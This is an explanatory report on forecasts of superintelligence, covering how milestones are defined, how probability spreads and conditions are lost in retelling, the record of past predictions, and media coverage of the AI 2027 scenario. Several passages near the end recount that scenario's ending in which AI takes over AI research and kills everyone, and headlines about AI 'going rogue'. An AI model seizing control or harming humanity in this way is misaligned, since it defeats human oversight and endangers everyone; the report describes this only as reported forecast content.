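# Forecasts of imminent superintelligence: how the dates are made, why they are repeated, and what they depend on

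## What does a date for superintelligence refer to?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. No system had reached that level by December 2026. Many people publish dates for when one will, and a good number of those dates are near-term claims, meaning claims that superintelligence or a similar milestone is likely within about five years. Forecasters use *timeline* to mean their estimate of how long it will take to reach a milestone.

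A forecast that gives only a year for superintelligence is ambiguous. The year may refer to a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, and to either the first working system in a laboratory or the point at which AI has changed the economy. It may be the single most likely year, or the year by which the probability reaches 50%. It may also depend on certain other things happening first. The gap between two people's dates is therefore a poor measure of how much they disagree, since they may both say "2030" and expect very different things, or give dates decades apart and not disagree at all.

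### The milestones

Writers set different thresholds for superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. In its example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and a superintelligence would reliably beat them in perhaps a tenth of the time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast by a small research group, compares the system with individuals. The system's lead over the best humans must be twice their lead over the median professional. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, uses the word even more loosely, for AI that can take over AI research and perhaps nothing else.

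Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but writers differ on which humans and which work. Genewein and colleagues use the median person as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult and scores AI on tests that psychologists developed for people. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%. Some definitions use economic results instead of ability. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires 10% annual growth of the world economy.

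*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this approach, arguing that human cognition is not general, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. Even if human cognition is general, an "AGI date" without a definition could refer to any of these events.

Surveys of AI researchers use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a wording that goes back to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2024 survey told respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave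 one group of respondents the strict definition and another group an easier one with the same initials, *human-level* machine intelligence, under which machines need only beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development use two further milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI, the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. In early 2025, the group's definition of SAR required it to match a project's best researchers if there were 30 times as many of them,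 each working 30 times as fast. By December 2025, it only had to match the best researchers without either multiplier, so the earlier and later SAR dates refer to different events.

| Milestone | Human yardstick | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | A typical or well-educated person, depending on the writer | Most cognitive work |
| SAR | The best AI researchers | AI research only |
| TED-AI | Top experts in each field | Virtually all cognitive work |
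| HLMI, strict wording | Human workers, on both quality and price | Every task, including physical ones |
| Superintelligence | Far beyond the best humans | Virtually all cognitive work |

The table lists the milestones roughly from least to most demanding, though two rows fit that order badly. A SAR must be more skilled than an AGI, but in a much narrower field, so it could arrive first. HLMI in its strict sense is broader than TED-AI because it includes physical work such as wiring a new house, and it adds a condition about cost. A superintelligence that could outthink every living physicist would not qualify as HLMI without cheap robots to do such work.

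### Capability, deployment, transformation

Two forecasters who agree on the milestone may still have different moments in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages. The first is when an AI system has the capability, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is deployment, when people build that capability into widely used products and ways of working. The third is the onset of transformation, when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or the balance of power between states become large enough to measure.

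They give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both can be right, because the economist's forecast doesn't cover when AGI will be built. A laboratory might have the system running in 2030, and firms might then need fifteen years to reorganise their work around it, settle who is liable for its mistakes and win over regulators.

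People disagree about how long the gap would be. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues also point out that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, which electrical equipment could not do. Electrification therefore shows that a long delay is possible, but gives little guidance on whether to expect one here.

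The third stage has no agreed test either. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the Centre for Future Generations, lists several, including AI accounting for the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or for more than half of all wages. Mowshowitz adds events that fall outside the three stages, such as a point of no return after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come well before economists notice a change in the statistics.

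This explanation may not account for every large gap between dates. Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labor", and the resulting date was nearly seventy years later than the one for HLMI. Sarma and colleagues say that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the question told respondents, in the same words as the HLMI question, to think of feasibility and not adoption. Grace and colleagues suggest, among other possibilities, that some respondents ignored this instruction, but say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

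### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

A forecaster who takes uncertainty seriously assigns some probability to superintelligence arriving next year, some to the year after, and some to the distant future or never, rather than choosing a single date. Here is an invented example of such a forecast, as of the last day of 2026.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
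|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 13% | 31% |
| 2029 | 9% | 40% |
| 2030 | 7% | 47% |
| 2031 | 5% | 52% |
| 2032–2040, spread evenly | 24% | 76% |
| After 2040, or never | 24% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median, the point at which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, falls in 2031. Both correctly summarize the same forecast, but a newspaper that prints only "2027" omits that the forecaster gives that year just an 18% chance, and that she sees a one-in-four chance of superintelligence not arriving before 2041. Readers also can't distinguish her forecast from one that gives 2027 a 70% chance, because both have the same mode.

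The trouble grows if 2027 passes without incident. Suppose the forecaster learns nothing else in the meantime. She strikes out the first row and rescales the remaining 82% so that it adds up to 100%. The most likely year is now 2028, at about 16%, and the median has slipped from 2031 to 2034. To someone who heard only "2027" this looks like a failed prediction followed by a convenient postponement, although she has merely applied her original table. (A forecaster who *does* keep postponing a confident date looks much the same from outside, which is a good reason to ask for the whole table at the start.)

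Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, then gave for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo put only 27% on arrival by that point. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord doubts that any single number can summarise such a curve, and says most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". Ord's own median, for AI that transforms the world, is 2038, but Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that arrival within nine months was impossible to rule out.

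Kokotajlo is also the lead author of the best-known example of the confusion, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress. The year in the title was the group's mode at publication, and their medians were later. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared its median-based dates with the old mode and reported the difference as a delay. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project corrects the newspapers and concedes that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

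### Preconditions and conditional forecasts

A precondition is something that must be true, or must happen, before a milestone can be reached by a given route. The last few words matter, because there may be more than one route. Genewein and colleagues describe four that lead from AGI to superintelligence:

- Developers go on scaling up the present methods, with larger models, more data and more computing power (which people in the field call *compute*).
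- Someone finds a substantially different method.
- Many AGI systems work together so well that the collective is superintelligent even though no member is.
- AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. This is recursive self-improvement.

The four can run in parallel, and progress on one may help the others.

Every route to superintelligence requires enough chips and electricity to run the finished system, and developers who are willing and free to build it. Other requirements are specific to one route. Scaling on human writing needs a continuing supply of good text, which may run out later this decade. A collective of AGI systems needs ways to divide up work and stop errors from spreading among its members. Recursive self-improvement needs AI that can do most of an AI researcher's job.

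If a precondition is necessary on every route to superintelligence, the forecast can't be more probable than the precondition. Someone who sees a 60% chance that it will hold by 2030 cannot consistently give superintelligence by 2030 more than 60%. A precondition for only one route does not limit the forecast in this way. If the supply of human text does run out, that counts against one version of scaling, but the sceptic still has to address the other routes and the use of text that AI systems generate themselves. Enthusiasts can also claim too much, by treating the removal of one obstacle on a route as proof that no others remain.

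Forecasters often assume that a precondition will hold, which makes their forecast conditional, as in "if nobody deliberately slows development, then probably by such a year". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for instance, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Grace and colleagues asked their respondents to suppose that science would continue without major disruption. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that AI investment and progress will continue, at whatever rate, but note that this is not certain.

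An unconditional forecast has to include the chance that the condition fails. Take another invented case. A forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by a certain year if nobody slows development, and 10% if somebody does. She thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. Her unconditional probability is then

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

If the 50% is quoted without its condition, readers will think she gives the milestone even odds, when her overall forecast is 38%. The condition also determines what would count as a miss. If governments impose a pause, the 50% can't be tested, and her forecast should be judged by the 38%.

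### Who the futurists are

A futurist, in the broad sense, is anyone who writes or speaks to the public about long-range technological change, professionally or not. At least four kinds of people fit this definition. One is foresight consultants, who advise companies and governments, often using scenarios, which describe several contrasting futures so that a client can prepare for them without deciding which is most likely. Readers can easily mistake a scenario with a year in its title for a prediction.

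Popular authors use their own criteria. Ray Kurzweil has written two books on the "singularity", a point of runaway technological growth. Another author tracks the approach of superintelligence with a checklist, *Alan’s ASI indicators (first 50)*, which includes faster-than-light travel and a ban on human drivers. Faster-than-light travel conflicts with physics as now understood, and a ban depends on legislators, so a system could meet every definition given above without satisfying either item.

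Company leaders form another group. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Company leaders see systems that outsiders do not, and they also have a financial stake in what the public believes. The last group is forecasting researchers, who survey experts, run prediction markets, extrapolate trends, or build models of how computing power turns into ability. The groups overlap. Kokotajlo, for example, builds such models and has also written one of the most widely read scenarios in the field.

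## How have earlier forecasts of machine intelligence turned out?

Researchers have been forecasting when machines will reach human-level intelligence since the 1950s, and every forecast that superintelligence would arrive by now has been wrong. For narrower achievements, such as an AI's score on a mathematics test a few years ahead, several of the largest recent errors came from people who expected too little progress.

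### Simon, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Herbert Simon, who helped to found AI research and later won a Nobel prize in economics, forecast in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". The deadline for this forecast, one of the most quoted in the field, was therefore 1980, though writers often date the forecast itself to 1965, when it appeared in one of Simon's books. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early forecasts to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that the surrounding passage is about how people and machines would divide work. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, meaning those where machines outdid them least. His examples included manual work in rough surroundings, face-to-face services and some kinds of unstructured problem-solving.

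On that reading, Simon was not forecasting HLMI in the strict sense, because machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people would leave no such jobs. His claim about capability was still wrong, since no machine in 1980 could do everything that human workers did. He based it on the programs of the day. In a 1957 talk he said that machines could already think, learn and create, that these abilities would grow rapidly, and that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. (A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.) Simon names no preconditions in either passage. Langlois (2002) finds in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that the 1960 essay's economic forecasts, about which tasks would go to people and which to computers, have held up remarkably well.

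The mathematician I. J. Good predicted when an "ultraintelligent machine" would arrive. He meant something close to superintelligence, a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Muehlhauser collects four of Good's dates, all of which have passed. In 1959, Good thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within a century. If it did, he guessed it would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, in 1965 he gave better than even odds by the end of the twentieth century, and in 1970 he estimated 1994, give or take ten years.

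In 1962, Good based his forecast on evolution. It took billions of years to produce a baby's brain, but our ancestors were human for only about a million of them, so he reasoned that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The rest would mostly be a matter of money. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and probably to be "ultraparallel". Today's leading systems are enormous artificial neural networks running on chips that do many calculations at once. Good described the hardware and the general approach well decades in advance, but this did not help him predict the date.

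In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Aware that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for the previous thirty years, he also gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the range he gave runs to the end of 2030.

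Vinge relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he set out how the forecast could fail. Hardware first had to match the brain, which most participants at a 1992 workshop thought was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. In that case, computers might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain, and superhuman intelligence might never come. In notes from 2003, printed in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still considered the range reasonable. He now thought the strongest objection was that engineers might obtain the raw computing power but be unable to organise it, because they could not manage large software projects. Readers can check these conditions separately from the date, which they cannot do with Simon's forecast.

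Ray Kurzweil's two main forecasts are for dates still in the future. He told Science Friday, a radio programme, that in 1999 he had predicted computers would reach AGI by 2029 and pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gave about 2045 for the singularity, which PC Gamer's *Google’s AI visionary says we’ll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* describes as the merging of human brains with AI. In *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, an interview about his 2024 sequel, he kept both dates, though he thought computers would probably pass the Turing test sooner. He bases his forecasts on a computing trend that has followed a straight line on a logarithmic graph for 81 years, through relays, transistors and integrated circuits.

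Kurzweil's definition of AGI has varied more than his date. On the radio, he described it as a computer that can do anything a human can do. *Ray Kurzweil’s New Book*, a review in JD Supra, explains that his 2024 book requires the system to equal the top experts in every field, which is close to TED-AI. A system could plausibly meet one of these standards in 2029 but not the other. Wink, a blogger who took notes on the book, records that Kurzweil has a bet with a friend on whether a machine will pass a stricter version of the Turing test by 2029, which will settle part of the question.

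The dates of Kurzweil's shorter-range forecasts have already passed. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had volunteers assess the predictions in his 1999 book. The volunteers rated them surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own scoring was very inaccurate, which is a reason to ignore any forecaster's scoring of himself. His AGI date may also prove more accurate than that of experts in 1999, who expected human-level AI to take a hundred years, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), an announcement for one of his talks.

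Early researchers as a group were less optimistic than the famous quotations suggest, and some of the quotations are doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser gives reasons to believe him: the reporter called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that a robot which could barely manage a straight corridor was fit to roam the moon for months. But Minsky was optimistic, and had written in 1967 that most of the problem would be solved within a generation. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, 32% said twenty to fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty, the only one of the three answers that has not yet been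 proved wrong.

### Ninety-five predictions

Forecasts by famous people are a poor sample. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger set of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI's arrival. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% probability, or the median forecast of a panel. If a forecaster had dated only superintelligence, or only something short of human level, Armstrong used that date unadjusted, so the 95 dates refer to milestones of different difficulty.

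The predicted dates were scattered, and two forecasters often differed by fifty years. Even so, 34 of the 95 dates fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecaster made the prediction. One popular explanation is that a date twenty years away is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too distant for anyone to refute her during her career. Armstrong and Sotala found that the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had much the same spread of lead times as the rest, and they suspected that the newer predictions had the same faults.

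Armstrong and Sotala also tested another popular explanation, the "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* proposed in 2007. According to this law, people predict that AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after, so the law fails as stated. The test does not rule out a looser tendency to hope for AI at some point in one's life. For example, a thirty-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years expects to live to see it, but her date is well before her expected death.

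Armstrong and Sotala expected poor forecasts before they looked at the data. People learn to judge well when they repeat a task and soon find out whether they were right, and someone dating the first human-level AI gets no such practice. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work and money, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, for which nobody could sensibly estimate the date of a proof. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) recounts that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved it in November 2026. Such a problem can stay unsolved for 167 years and then be solved suddenly, so a forecast that depends on a new idea should allow for early dates as well as late ones.

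The paper's best-known result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rests on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace, the lead author of the 2024 survey of AI researchers, explained the error in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* The public dataset has no column for whether a forecaster is an expert, but it does have one for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. That label applies to 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala reported as coming from experts. Sotala agreed that they must have misread the column. Kurzweil, Good and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts because they gave reasons for some predictions and not for others.

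Armstrong then gave a new breakdown, using an edited version of the data that sorts people by occupation. In it, "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
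| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, though each is small. The differences may not reflect knowledge, since people who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to take up work on it. Armstrong still sees a looser cluster, with a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "everyone else". The forecasts also still disagree widely and still don't fit the Maes-Garreau law, since neither finding depends on who counts as an expert.

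It is unclear how well the cluster represents forecasters in general. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in a version of this collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one man's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He also found only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992. The commercial excitement of the 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. People who make the familiar complaint that AI has always been twenty years away therefore overlook two decades in which hardly anyone in the collection gave a date.

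### Forecasts that expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics, and the rest were experts on AI and other subjects. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to this result and to the scores that AI reached on three benchmarks.

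| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A single event forecast at 2.3% proves little, since about one in 43 such events should happen. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about one in 500. They were not independent, because faster progress in language models raised all the scores together. Both groups seem to have made one large mistake about the speed of that progress, with the superforecasters further off.

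The same people were too optimistic about some other technologies, so general pessimism about technology does not explain the mistake. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. They also expected far too much of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers. Individual participants failed to beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend, and the pooled median forecasts did not clearly beat it.

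An analyst writing for the funder Coefficient Giving found that participants in a forecasting contest on the website Metaculus underestimated benchmark results but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the Olympiad that every AI forecast is too cautious.

More recent short-range forecasts have come closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a best score of 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%, and on a cybersecurity test their forecast was 20 points too low. These forecasts were easier than the tournament's because they looked much less far ahead, but short-range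 forecasts still go wrong. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its author's earlier forecast, which gave an 80% chance that no AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. By June a Claude model had finished one of the Pokémon games in about fifty hours of play.

Daniel Kokotajlo forecast more accurately than most, and over a longer period. In 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored 35 claims it made for 2022 to 2024 and rated 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The scores are one reviewer's judgement, and the reviewer thought the story got the overall pace of progress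 right.

Some of Kokotajlo's misses were events that came earlier than he predicted. He expected AI to first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. Both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not appear. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists these misses. Its author, Scott Alexander, worked with Kokotajlo on the later scenario and is therefore not a neutral judge.

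The 2021 scenario is good evidence that someone could foresee the general course of AI three years ahead. It is weaker evidence that Kokotajlo can do it again, because people single out successful forecasts afterward from many that nobody graded. His next scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), he and his colleagues estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace.

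### "They were wrong before"

Many people infer from the record of earlier forecasts that anyone who now expects superintelligence soon must also be wrong. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of failed forecasts, supplies examples for this argument, but its entries need checking against the originals. It lists Vinge's forecast as ending in 2023 and omits his range, which runs to 2030. Its entry for Simon stops before the passage on comparative advantage and counts his twenty-year forecast from 1965.

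Until superintelligence exists, a forecast of its arrival can only fail or remain open, so even a perfectly accurate record would show no successes, however good the forecasters were. If superintelligence arrives in 2035, someone who predicted that year in 2012 will have been right, but their forecast will have stayed open until then, while forecasts of 2020 have already failed. Weather forecasters have a hit rate because it sometimes rains when they predict rain. The 15 failures that Armstrong and Sotala counted don't provide a comparable measure, since none of the 95 forecasts could yet have come true.

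The failed forecasts count against the methods behind them. Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprising number of forecasters relied only on their own intuition. Others predicted AI for the year when computers would match the brain's processing power, often without showing that processing power was all that was missing. A new date based on either kind of reasoning deserves little trust. But distrusting a forecaster only returns us to what we would have believed without the forecast, and isn't a reason to believe the opposite. If someone's rain forecasts prove worthless, the chance of rain tomorrow is still whatever is usual for that time of year.

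Armstrong and Sotala concluded that any AI date needs much wider uncertainty, but people who cite the old failures usually use them to argue for a later date. Some participants in the 2022 tournament did this. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists the poor record of forecasts about advanced AI, with Kurzweil as an example, among the many arguments that teams gave for long timelines. The superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system, which had to pass a two-hour Turing test among other things, was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. Both dates may yet prove right, but the superforecasters who made these long-range forecasts had also given the Olympiad result a 1 in 43 chance.

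Enthusiasts would also be wrong to treat the superforecasters' mistake about the Olympiad as proof that their other forecasts are wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views about long-term risks, including those from AI. Williams, who is sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, grants that people who expected rapid progress seem to have been more accurate about capabilities. But he doubts their claims about how soon AI will start improving itself and how suddenly the world will change, which benchmark scores can't settle.

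The critics who were most accurate in the 1960s argued about methods. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI programs of the day in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Armstrong and colleagues observe that, by every reasonable measure, he should have been less accurate than the scientists who had launched the field at Dartmouth College in 1956, but he was more accurate. Muehlhauser expected little from the report but thought it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a related point in 1961. He argued that computers were poor at recognising patterns, translating languages and exercising judgement, and might need a quite different design that spread each function over many components.

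Those objections concerned step-by-step programs written by hand. Present systems are neural networks that learn from data, with each function spread over many components, and they recognise images and translate well. So the reasons Simon and Good were wrong don't apply to a forecast made in 2026. To repeat Dreyfus's success, a sceptic has to identify something that current methods cannot produce and explain why, as he did.

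## Why do near-term dates spread without their conditions?

Most people who hear that superintelligence is coming in 2027 hear it secondhand, from an article about a forecast or a talk by someone who read the article. Each writer has to shorten the forecast, and giving the year without its probability and conditions is shorter. This alone explains some of the loss. Critics also blame money, competition for attention and forecasters' own habits, but the evidence for these is uneven.

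### How 2027 travelled

*AI 2027* is the easiest case to follow because its authors' views are on record. Scott Alexander announced it on Astral Codex Ten the day it was published in April 2025, under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median for the start of runaway progress had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and other team members had even later medians. They kept 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

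Readers who went straight to the scenario did not see this at the top, where Kokotajlo and colleagues called the story their "best guess" and one of many possible futures. They added a note about modes and medians on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The group says, with some justification, that it had stressed its uncertainty elsewhere in the document. But it was not strict about the distinction between mode and median either. Lifland recalls in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they tried to write what seemed most likely, and that one could debate whether this means "the median or the mode or whatever".

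Kokotajlo, the lead author, had already left out the probability in an interview, telling a New York Times columnist that the group predicted AI "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". The columnist, whose article ran in Malaysia's The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), did keep a condition, writing that AI would become a superhuman coder in early 2027 if current trends held. A reader could still conclude from Kokotajlo's own words that the group simply expected superhuman AI in 2027.

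Other outlets changed the event as well as the confidence. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one of the two endings it then kills everyone in mid-2030, and the other ending is more hopeful. The headline of Cityview's *We will all be dead by 2030* (2025), a column in a Des Moines magazine, reflects only the extinction ending. BBC World Service's video *AI2027* (2025) came with a description of a research paper predicting that AI will go rogue in 2027 and cause human extinction within a decade. Three days later, Kanchwala (2025) retold the BBC's version for an Indian newspaper in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?* and put the extinction in 2037, apparently by adding ten years to 2027. By January 2026, an article from the business magazine Inc., *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), attributed to Kokotajlo a prediction that the world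 would end in April 2027, three years before the extinction in his scenario.

Some retellings keep a qualification. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* says superintelligence "could" emerge by 2027. The news site DIGIT mentions an assumption that most others leave out, that the computing power used for training does not increase. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* corrects people who took 2027 for a certainty, but calls it a "central estimate", a term that fits a median but not a mode.

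The Guardian's report of January 2026, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, was among the more careful. It noted that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. But the story was about Kokotajlo, and it gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. AI Futures Project complains that this and several other articles mistook the default display on its forecasting website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median for AI that outperforms top experts was then December 2030. The story had therefore compared Kokotajlo's earlier most likely year with Lifland's median and presented the difference as a change of mind.

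The pattern recurred in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues published a forecast with a condition and a range. They expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. Their title omits both the condition and the range, and states only that it "looks like" the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) quoted the range correctly but then wrote, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." He was arguing against the forecast, so he can't have dropped the range out of enthusiasm for it.

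The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did something similar in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He first reports that Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. A few paragraphs later, he writes that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". Kokotajlo may well expect that, but it doesn't follow from the first statement, which covers two years. By contrast, in the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the military news site Defense One, superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", and the word "may" was enough to keep the headline accurate.

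Omitting the condition about a slowdown does the most harm. Four months before the November update, AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and forcing the companies to disclose more (Axios, *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). The group thinks people can delay it and wants them to. Readers told only that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 are likely to conclude that nobody can do anything about it.

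### Futurists and their sources

Matthew Griffin runs a foresight consultancy, the 311 Institute, and gives keynote speeches. A month after the scenario's authors added their note, Griffin (2025), in *New report forecasts Human Level AGI in 2027*, told readers that they expected AGI in 2027 and superintelligence months later. He kept more of the forecast's qualifications than many journalists did. He explains that it assumes continued exponential progress, which he calls plausible but not guaranteed, and he quotes a critic. But he gives no probability and does not mention that the authors' medians were later. The short question-and-answer summary at the foot of the page also leaves out the assumption. It calls the authors "researchers from OpenAI", although the article itself says only that they have experience at institutions like OpenAI, and Kokotajlo had left the company the year before.

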